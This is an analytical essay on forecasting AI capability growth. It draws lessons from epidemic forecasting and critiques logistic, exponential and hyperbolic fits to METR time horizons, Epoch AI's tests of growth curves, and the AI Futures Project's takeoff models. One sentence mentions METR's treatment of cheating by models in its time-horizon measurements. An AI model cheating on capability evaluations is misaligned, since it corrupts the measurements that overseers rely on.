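The researchers fitted the model to Spain's official figures for active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools and universities had closed on 11 March, and a strict lockdown had begun on 14 March. They used a Bayesian method, which assigns probabilities to all the parameter values compatible with the data. The model matched the past well, but the 95% range for the future included both a flattening epidemic and one that kept growing exponentially. The parameters led to a peak in only 26% of cases.

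The model's formulas show how little could be determined from the data. The table uses parameter values close to those from the Spanish fit and varies only p, roughly the share of confined people who leave confinement each day. Day 18 is 29 March.

| Leaving confinement each day | Active cases on day 18, compared with the first row | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 | day 54 |
| 0.2% | 1.01 | day 62 |
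| 0.3% | 1.03 | day 87 |
| 0.7% | 1.09 | confinement alone brings no peak |

A 9% difference in the number of cases separates an epidemic that peaks within two months from one that confinement does not stop. Official case counts in March 2020 had much larger errors than that. In the last row, the doubling time rises from under two days before confinement to about a month in the long run. The curve would show a dramatic slowdown, but the epidemic would still be growing exponentially.

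On 30 March, Spain closed all non-essential businesses, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The forecast behind the 26% figure described what would happen under the earlier measures, so this peak does not show that the figure was wrong. Castro and colleagues think the stricter measures may have been important in causing the peak.

Data from after the peak improved the forecast less than one might expect. With data up to 18 April, the range of likely futures looked much narrower, but the actual figures departed from the most likely path after about two weeks. With data up to 9 May, the likely dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

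To find out whether poor data were to blame, they generated complete, noise-free data from the model itself, using the parameters in the last row of the table as the true values. When they fitted the model to the growing phase alone, the futures compatible with the data still varied widely, and there was still a 3% chance that confinement would stop the epidemic. Some of this spread arises because the method allowed for noise of unknown size even though there was none. The experiment shows how sensitive the later course is to small changes in the parameters, but it doesn't show that perfect data would be useless to someone who knew they were perfect.

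Adding more days of data sometimes widened the range of the forecast, with both artificial and real data. Forecasts were least certain for regions close to the threshold between slowing the epidemic and stopping it, where a small change in a parameter reverses the outcome.

### What becomes known early and what becomes known late

A model is structurally identifiable, as distinct from practically identifiable, if perfect data would determine its parameters. In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) proved that six common epidemic models, including generalized forms of the logistic curve, are structurally identifiable from the number of new cases, though one of them is only if the starting conditions are known. The proofs assume that the measurements contain no error and that the outbreak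 follows the model.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) works out when each feature of an outbreak can be estimated from noisy data. The paper simulates a fast SIR outbreak with little noise and calculates how much more probable the true value of each feature became with each day's data.

The initial growth rate was the first quantity that could be estimated well. After five days, or about four doublings, its true value was more than 25 times as probable as before. The timing and height of the peak took longer to estimate, but were well known by the time the peak arrived. The reproductive number and the final size of the outbreak were still poorly known at the peak, and became clearer only during the decline, when falling case numbers showed how quickly people recover. The transmission rate β was the hardest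 to estimate.

The growth rate can be estimated first, but it is useful mainly for forecasting the near future. The peak becomes certain only as it happens, which is too late to forecast it. Slow, mild outbreaks were generally harder to learn about than fast, severe ones, even though they provided more days of data before the peak.

Longer data series do usually help. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of practical identifiability, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the upper and lower ends of a confidence interval. An index of 1 means that the upper end is ten times the lower. Across a range of growth and epidemic models, the index generally fell as the researchers used more days of data and rose when they estimated several parameters at once. Castro and colleagues' finding is therefore an exception, but one that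 can occur just when a government has to decide whether its measures are enough.

The index also works for AI measurements. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, has an index of 0.18. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, has an index of 1.1, and the widest interval for GPT-5.6 Sol has an index of almost 3. As in an epidemic, the growth rate is the most precisely estimated quantity. But Karami and colleagues warn that a narrow interval may contain the true value less often than it should. METR also assumes exponential growth when it estimates the doubling time, so its interval contains no information about a ceiling.

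Some uncertainty remains even if all the parameters are known. Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, studied small outbreaks that health authorities bring under control. The final size of such an outbreak depends heavily on chance, such as whom the first few patients meet. The standard deviation of the final size exceeds its average unless authorities remove infectious people from circulation at least 2.41 times as fast as those people infect others.

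### Forecasts made during real outbreaks

The record of published forecasts fits the theory. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates 9.7 million forecasts of case numbers. Few teams did better than a simple baseline, and forecasts were least accurate when case numbers were changing fastest. The forecasters were also overconfident, especially in those periods.

*National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the combined forecast of case numbers from several teams was no better than a simple baseline at three and four weeks ahead. Forecasts of deaths did better, which makes sense because people die some time after they test positive, so case numbers give advance notice of deaths. Ordinary surveillance data contain no similar early signal for cases.

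Influenza forecasters have the same trouble with turning points. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers forecasts of US hospital admissions. In 2022–23, the combined forecast's 95% ranges contained the real figure 86% of the time one week ahead, but only 78% four weeks ahead. Accuracy fell when admissions were rising quickly or peaking.

Even after an outbreak ends, it can be hard to say when the turning point was. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, Zhao, Musa and colleagues (2019) fitted three S-shaped curves to Zika outbreaks in eight Brazilian states. In Bahia, each curve explained more than 98% of the variation in data from the whole outbreak, but they put the turning point on three different dates: 20 February, 27 February and 13 March 2016. When the researchers repeated the fits with shorter series,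 their estimates of the final size stabilised only once the data extended past the turning point. They suggested using the mosquito season to guess the turning point beforehand, since mosquitoes become less common in Brazil around May.

Some forecasts have dated the turning point correctly. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports one, completed on 10 April 2022, that gave 13 April for Shanghai's outbreak. It was made three days ahead, when a strict lockdown was already in force. One correct date is also weak evidence for a method, because modellers have less reason to write about the dates they got wrong.

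### How far the comparison with AI holds

METR's trend and the AI Futures Project's methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon don't use epidemic equations, so comparing them to epidemics is only an analogy. Armstrong's argument holds without the analogy because it applies to anything that grows exponentially at first and later approaches a ceiling. But the more specific lessons, such as how soon a turning point becomes visible and what kind of outside knowledge can help, depend on it.

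A disease cannot infect more people than there are in the population, so epidemic forecasters have an upper limit for K before the first case. AI capability has no agreed ceiling, and a time horizon, measured in hours, has no maximum. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, but that is a limit of the test. A logistic curve fitted to those scores can forecast when the test will stop being useful, but the models may keep improving after that.

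The mechanism that slows an epidemic is also well understood. People who have recovered are usually immune for a time, and people who are afraid stay at home. AI progress could slow because of a shortage of chips, data or money, or because the remaining research problems are harder, and each would have a different damping term. A chip shortage could resemble Armstrong's example, having no effect on growth until demand reaches supply and a strong effect afterwards. In that case, the trend in capabilities would give no warning, but figures on chip production might, just as the mosquito season gave information about Zika that the case counts lacked.

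AI also differs from the SIR model, in which the reproductive number can only fall as people become immune. AI that speeds up AI research would make r in the growth equation increase with y. Early data are as uninformative about a hidden acceleration as about a hidden ceiling, which is why the exponential and hyperbolic curves for coding uplift were indistinguishable after five months. The difficulty of locating a turning point is therefore not a reason to expect AI progress either to level off soon or to continue.

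New methods can restart growth in AI capability after it has levelled off. The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto followed a similar pattern, slowing in March and escalating again in late April. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* describes a model that allows for several phases, but it could detect each turning point only five to ten days after it had occurred. A single-phase curve would have missed the second wave altogether. Similarly, a logistic curve fitted to AI gains before the first reasoning models might have predicted the gains from the older method correctly without predicting the progress of AI as a whole.

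The data also differ, because health authorities count cases every day, while AI companies release major models at irregular intervals. But both kinds of forecaster rely on an indirect measure. Castro and colleagues assumed that confirmed cases were a constant fraction of all infections. A forecaster who uses benchmarks has to assume a similarly stable relationship between benchmark scores and real work, and Naam disputes that assumption.

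In both fields, the response to a forecast can change the outcome. One influential study calculated in September 2014 that Ebola could cause more than a million new cases by the following January if nobody intervened. Health workers did intervene, so the calculation was never directly tested. Sandberg and colleagues count a forecast as a success if it proves too gloomy because people acted on it. A forecast of rapid AI progress could slow development by persuading governments to restrict it, or speed it up by persuading investors to fund more of it.

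A forecast therefore needs to state which response it assumes. The 26% for Spain applied to the measures in force on 29 March, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments slow AI development in 2027, a missed date will not show whether the forecast's growth model was wrong.

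## Which growth curve fits AI data, and what happened next

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and found that the inflection point had already passed. METR had fitted an exponential to the same kind of data and seen no slowdown. New AI models soon exceeded the logistic curve's ceiling, so the dispute is a useful test of how reliably a curve that fits past data well can predict later results.

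### A curve that had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 models, each at the frontier when it came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR's original study had also tried a logistic curve and reported an inflection point far in the future. The new fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so very little of the data could show growth slowing.

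The paper's second model divides capability into two parts:

h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here h is the time horizon of a model released at time t, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Base ability, b, comes mainly from model size and training data. Reasoning ability, r, comes from later training in step-by-step reasoning and is zero for models without it. In the main version, b and r each follow a logistic curve. The fitted curve for b has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the curve for r has its on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models improved until larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then kept overall growth going for a while.

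A proof in the paper shows why such a model must level off. Suppose capability is the product of several logistic components with evenly spaced inflection points. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so two components that each grow at a rate of 1 make the product grow at a rate of 2. The rate falls to about 1 when one component levels off, and to zero when the other does. Growth ends because the number of components is finite. New components could keep it going, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely.

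The paper's stated goal is to show how fragile existing exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of its own, and it calls continued exponential improvement plausible. But the abstract argues that the data do not support exponential growth even in the short term, and the conclusion describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear".

### How the measure of error picks the winner

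The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between each curve and the time horizons METR measured. The errors appear to be in minutes squared, so their square roots give a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Two-part, logistic components | 204 | 14 minutes | Probability of the task results |
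| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| Two-part, flexible (spline) components | 512 | 23 minutes | Probability of the task results |
| Two-part, exponential components | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Probability of the task results |

The last column explains much of the logistic curve's apparent lead. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, because their time horizons are so much longer. GPT-2's time horizon was two seconds, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. If a curve gave GPT-2 two minutes, which is 60 times too long, and GPT-5 123 minutes, which is 10% too short, the squared error in minutes would be about 50 times as large for GPT-5 as for GPT-2. In logarithms, the squared error would be about 1,400 times as large for GPT-2 as for GPT-5.

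Fitting in minutes may suit a forecaster who cares only about the next model, because it follows the newest points closely. But METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the time horizon, so in minutes they are largest for the newest models, and a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain values. The logarithm of the time horizon also tracks ability more closely. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each AI from its results on all tasks, and after rescaling, these scores almost coincided with METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale.

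The table's comparison favours the logistic curve, which minimises the error that the table reports, while METR's exponential minimises a different one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. The last row shows how much the choice of error to minimise can matter. The two-part model with exponential components becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is zero, so the best version of it cannot have a larger error in minutes than METR's curve. The fitted version's error is more than eight times that of METR's curve because the fit minimised a different error.

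Even with the same measure of error for every curve, a good fit to old data would be weak evidence about the future. A logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling looks like an exponential, so the best logistic curve always fits at least as well as the best exponential. It also has three adjustable numbers instead of two, and there are only 15 AI models to fit. METR reported that its exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons, but this is also weak evidence. The time horizons rose about 4,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-5, and many steadily rising curves would explain most of such an increase.

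### The models measured afterwards

The paper doesn't give the ceiling of its logistic curve, but the curve must reach half that height on 6 June 2025. The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's values of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April, and about 113 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. A curve that passes between them is at roughly 105 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling near three and a half hours.

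Two weeks before the preprint, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (22 January 2026) had already reported a higher measurement. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite, which Ge and colleagues used, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note says it is unknown whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Given this uncertainty, Opus 4.5 alone could not refute the curve.

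Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the preprint. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, but that is on the revised suite, which also raised GPT-5's value by 55%, so the fairest comparison is between the two models. The logistic curve puts GPT-5 at about two thirds of the ceiling, which means no later model's time horizon should be much more than 1.5 times GPT-5's. On the revised suite, Opus 4.6's was 3.4 times GPT-5's. METR notes that error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for single models, because results are correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the ceiling in June, at 11.3 hours under METR's usual treatment of cheating.

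These results count strongly against an inflection in June 2025, but they don't confirm METR's original trend either. If the frontier time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level on the revised suite, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by February, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, somewhat above the long-run trend, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Within weeks, she decided that this forecast had been too cautious.

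The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Both were too low in February. After the model's inflection point in June 2026, its reasoning component can at most double. The second-hand reports from November put the newest models at about a work week, which suggests no plateau, but they allow only a rough comparison.

The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a more definite title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The preprint was framed as a question and offered "a competing hypothesis". The new abstract still states that a logistic fit to METR's current data puts the inflection point in the past, and that the goal is to show fragility rather than to forecast. It also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, and how the logistic curve later fared supports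 that call.

### Premature S-curves

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a "Hall of Fame" of misidentified S-curves. He ranks the World Energy Outlook second. Its forecasts repeatedly showed solar power's growth levelling off while installations kept rising. United Nations forecasts for countries with falling birth rates are third. The forecasters kept expecting the decline to slow, but it continued at the same pace, although South Korea's birth rate may have flattened recently.

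Alexander accepts that every exponential must end, but he objects to assuming that it ends just when somebody analyses it. Logistic fits encourage this mistake because they tend to put the inflection point close to the present. But he chose his cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail.

He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, from propellers to ramjets, each taking over when the previous one reached its limits. It then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. Ge and colleagues describe AI similarly, as a series of technologies that each level off, with growth continuing only while new ones arrive.

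Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will stop short of a particular level should either model what drives progress, including data centre growth and better algorithms, or fall back on a general rule about how long trends last. The two-part model includes a mechanism, but both its inflection dates come from METR's test results, without data on training costs or chip supply, so there is no independent evidence in the model that either component is near its limit.

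The best argument for Ge and colleagues' position is that an exponential curve has no end date, although the growth it describes must end. METR's original paper predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take a person a month. That forecast assumes growth won't slow much in that time, which the exponential fit cannot justify. METR's main comparison included only linear and hyperbolic alternatives. Another plausible curve that fits about as well is enough to show that the forecast is fragile, even if that curve turns out to be wrong.

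Forecasters can answer part of this criticism by stating how far ahead they expect the exponential to hold. They have to justify that limit with evidence other than the curve, such as plans for new data centres. The critics' claims need similar support. Later models don't refute the modest claim that METR's data allow a plateau, but the stronger claim that the inflection point had already passed looked wrong within a few months.

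### Testing curves on later models

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study that judged growth curves by how well they predicted later results. It asked whether progress had sped up, and used four metrics:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

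Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric: a single straight line (the slowest), two separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, a line with an extra logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The time horizons are on a log scale, so a straight line there means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

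Epoch AI tested the curves with expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates a forecaster who updates as new models come out. It fitted each curve to the data up to a starting date, recorded how far the curve missed later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The starting date was January 2024 for time horizons and ranged from June 2024 to January 2025 for the other metrics. Epoch AI measured errors for the next model and at three, six, nine and twelve months ahead, with six months ahead as the main test.

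It also removed single models or short stretches of data to check whether a few results determined which curve fit best. It then prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models, or all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

Across the Epoch index, time horizons and mathematics, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. But on each of these metrics, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that time horizons and the Epoch index are essentially the same picture on different scales. If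 so, the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend.

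This is much better evidence than a fit to past data, but it covers a short period. Depending on the metric, the tests span only two to four separate six-month periods, and the many forecasts within them overlap, so they depend on the same events. Epoch AI also wrote its list of curves in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to consider fitting two lines.

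The Epoch AI study also cannot settle the disagreement with Ge and colleagues, because none of the eight curves it tested levels off. Both studies attribute recent growth to reasoning, but Epoch AI extends that growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while Ge and colleagues expect it to flatten.

Nguyen and Fithian, like METR, cross-validated by holding out tasks rather than later AI models, and their statistical models don't use release dates at all. This kind of test shows which method best measures an AI that exists today, but not which curve will predict the next one.

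### A singularity from mismatched errors

Shortly after METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum post called *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* made the opposite claim to a plateau. It proposed the formula

H(t) = A ÷ (t_c − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, A a constant and t_c the date at which H becomes infinite. The exponent q came from an analogy with physics, where some quantities grow in this way as a material approaches a sudden change of state. The post reported that with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's.

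Larger values of q fitted even better, but each gave a different date:

| q | Time horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 |
| 2 | May 2026 |
| 3 | November 2026 |
| 4 | May 2027 |
| 5 | December 2027 |

The post's author preferred values up to 3, partly because exponents in physics are usually small, so the date depended heavily on an assumption from outside the data. The author took the infinite time horizon to mean that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, but not necessarily make research breakthroughs, which is less dramatic than the word "singularity" suggests.

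A reader called gjm then found that the post had fitted the two curves differently. It fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared error in the original units and the exponential by minimising squared error in logarithms, but compared the two in the original units. When gjm fitted the exponential the same way as the hyperbola, its total error was 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The post's author checked the code, agreed completely and added a correction at the top, but maintained that there were still theoretical reasons to look for hyperbolic growth.

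Ge and colleagues' table has the same mismatch, which made an imminent singularity look well supported in one case and a plateau in the other. Three of the five dates in the hyperbolic table have since passed without METR reporting infinite time horizons.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* proposes measuring AI against how reliably humans complete tasks of the same length, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. Its author expects this human-relative time horizon to grow hyperbolically, but thinks METR's own measure is probably exponential. The AI researcher Jacob Hilton considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's time horizons (*Jacob Hilton's Shortform*). Epoch AI's two lines are compatible with that view, since each describes exponential growth, with a single change of pace between them.

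### What six to twelve months can settle

How soon data from new models can show that a curve is wrong depends on how far away the turning point is. The next table shows how many times too high an exponential forecast will be if growth is really logistic. It assumes that the forecaster knows the present time horizon and growth rate exactly, and that the present doubling time is 131 days.

| True inflection point | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
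|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.5 | 3.5 | 24 |
| In one year | 1.07 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| In two years | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.8 |

If growth is at its inflection point today, an exponential forecast will be 3.5 times too high after a year, which is larger than METR's usual error of a factor of two in either direction. A year of measurements can therefore test the claim that growth has already reached its inflection point, the kind of claim that Ge and colleagues' logistic curve failed to support. But if the inflection point is two years away, an exponential forecast will be only 8% too high after one year. It will be more accurate than nearly any alternative at lead times of six or twelve months and still be badly wrong later.

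Accelerating curves cause the same difficulty in the other direction. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzes METR's results with a statistical model that estimates each task's difficulty and each AI's ability together. It compares four curves for how ability changes over time. All four fitted the data about equally well, but they gave different dates for when AI would reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years.

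| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, meaning exponential time horizons | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates for one month that are ten months apart, and dates for 125 years that are more than two and a half years apart. The straight line's 95% range for 125 years, June 2031 to October 2033, contains neither of the other two dates. Each range allows for uncertainty about the curve's parameters but assumes the curve is the right one. The ranges are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

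The author also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The fit barely changed the probability distribution assumed for that date, so the data provided almost no information about when such a singularity would occur, or whether one would.

Longer data series will help to choose between these curves only if the process that produces the data stays the same. If a forecaster had run Epoch AI's test on all the results available in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a single line might well have done best. The line that later predicted best described reasoning models, and there was no data on them yet.

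## Forecasting takeoff with models in which AI speeds up AI research

Curves fitted to past results can't show an acceleration that hasn't begun. If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves their successors, forecasts based on past growth rates will be too low. Takeoff forecasters therefore model how AI affects the pace of research, weighing the help that better AI gives against the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

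### A small exponent with large effects

The simplest model of this kind is a single equation:

dS/dt = g · S^(1+ε)

S is software efficiency relative to today. When S is 10, developers need a tenth of today's computing power to reach the same capability. The present growth rate of S is g, and ε sets how that rate changes as software improves. If ε is zero, the growth rate stays at g and S grows exponentially. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises as software improves, which is hyperbolic growth. If ε is negative, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

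When ε is not zero, the solution is

S(t) = (1 − ε · g · t)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, S reaches infinity at t = 1 ÷ (ε · g). Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before that date. The table assumes efficiency currently grows fivefold a year, which makes g the natural logarithm of 5, or 1.61.

| ε | S after 1 year | S after 2 years | S after 5 years | Infinite after |
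|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.4 | 16 | 370 | never |
| 0 | 5.0 | 25 | 3,100 | never |
| 0.05 | 5.4 | 33 | 30,000 | 12.4 years |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 49 | 12 million | 6.2 years |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 174 | already infinite | 3.1 years |

After one year, software efficiency would be 5.0 times its starting level under steady growth and 5.8 times on a path that reaches infinity in six years. Nobody can measure software efficiency precisely enough to tell the two apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates of the yearly gain, and those for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5x to 10x. After two years the two paths differ by a factor of two, but by then a third of the time before the explosion has passed.

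The exponent combines two opposing effects, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A tenfold gain in software efficiency produces AI that is better at research, which multiplies research effort by 10^M. But each further tenfold gain takes 10^β times as much accumulated research as the last. Growth accelerates if M is greater than β. In the equation above, ε is M − β.

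When only humans do research, M is zero and ε is negative. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI would have to contribute enough to outweigh this growing need for effort. Because ε is the difference between two uncertain numbers, a modest error in either can change its sign. If β is 1, the model reaches infinity in about six years with an M of 1.1, but growth slows with an M of 0.9.

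### From brain comparisons to time horizons

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's later model, GATE, already included this feedback. Both estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that can do all human work, using the human brain as a guide. They divided AI research into many tasks and assumed that AI would take over more of them as effective compute (the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency) grew. GATE also tracks how AI changes the wider economy and how that pays for more chips.

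Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 when every parameter is at its median.

The AI Futures Project replaced the brain comparison with METR's time horizons in the model it published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The milestone was a superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the Automated Coder (AC). It must match what the company's programmers could do if there were 30 copies of each, all working 30 times as fast. The model gave about 45% weight each to exponential growth in time horizons and to faster growth, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Lifland told AXRP that he picked the 10% crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable.

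### A forecast that hardly depended on its starting point

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code in mid-2025. The main objection concerned the curve with shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes T₀ months, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

The result never exceeds 10 × T₀, however large n becomes. The model's central value for T₀ was 4.5 months, so this curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, regardless of today's time horizon or the threshold chosen for a superhuman coder. The next table shows how long the curve takes to reach Lifland's central threshold of 20,000 hours, about ten working years. The table leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

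| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Months, each doubling 10% shorter | Months, constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 42 | 117 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 45 | 234 |

Making the starting point 60 billion times worse delays the milestone by only eight months. A Reddit user tried the same change in the full simulation, which also includes the exponential curve. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

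The forecast relied partly on data, because the initial doubling time came from METR's measurements. But the 10% figure mattered just as much, and the simulation included no uncertainty in either that figure or the starting time horizon. It therefore gave a misleadingly narrow range of dates for this curve.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters had himself estimated. Even the "exponential" version was faster than exponential once the model had added these speed-ups. And a graph that the group had shared as its prediction did not come from the model at all.

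Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model well, and they dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. But they defended the approach, replying that a forecast that leaves out every unmeasured factor leaves out some of the most important ones, and that critics had not offered a better model. They also argued that even without the disputed curve, the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be above 10%.

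They defend the curve by arguing that growth must at some point become faster than exponential, because an AI able to outperform people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. They also think it is easier to progress from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks than from one-day to ten-day tasks, since an AI that can work for a century already has most of the skills it needs. Even if both arguments are right, they are as consistent with the horizon becoming infinite in 2045 as in 2028. Lifland accepts that people with different intuitions will choose different curves, and he expects this to remain a problem until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

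The group soon added uncertainty to the 10% figure, but a different mistake mattered more. The model had assumed that if AI doubles the speed of research, software efficiency will grow twice as fast for as long as that help lasts. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. With diminishing returns, a one-time doubling of research effort raises the growth rate at first, but the rate gradually returns to what it would have been, leaving efficiency at a permanently higher level.

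### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The group's next model corrected this. With every parameter at its median, the old model had forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 with the faster-than-exponential curve. The new one forecast December 2031. About two years of the five-year difference came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. New parameter estimates, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about one year.

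The model has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend along effective compute instead of calendar time, so progress slows if companies run short of chips or researchers and speeds up if AI does more of the research. The stage ends when the time horizon reaches the level the forecaster chose for an Automated Coder. Lifland put about 90% weight on faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon, up from 45% in the old model, but gave a wide range for how much shorter each doubling is than the last.

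The second stage leads from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. At the start of this stage, the AI still lacks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. Perfect coding alone has limited value, because a company with a fixed number of chips can only run so many experiments. Lifland recalls that in the model, even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times as fast. Better taste makes every experiment more valuable, so the limit on experiments restricts its benefits less.

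In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model calculates how long it takes to reach superintelligence. The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all mental tasks. In some simulations, going from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence takes a few months. In others, the acceleration fades and further progress requires more chips.

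The outcome depends mainly on whether better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. With the old model's median settings, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the feedback equation describes research speed instead of software efficiency, these ratios correspond to ε values of about 0.5 and −0.3. But doublings get quicker in 38% of the new model's simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the old model. Coding improvements and additional chips, which these ratios leave out, make takeoff faster in every simulation.

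Lifland did not adopt the results of the Monte Carlo simulation unchanged.

| Forecast of December 2025 | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for an Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Superintelligence within one year of it | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |

He made the arrival date later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and leaves out possible shortages of training data. He made his takeoff forecast faster because the model also leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production. Kokotajlo, whose parameters gave earlier dates, made his median for the Automated Coder a year later, at 2030. He said he trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for arrival dates.

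Takeoff speed can't be calculated by subtracting one median date from another. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the August 2026 update, Lifland gave medians about three years apart for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Both dates have long tails, and the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences.

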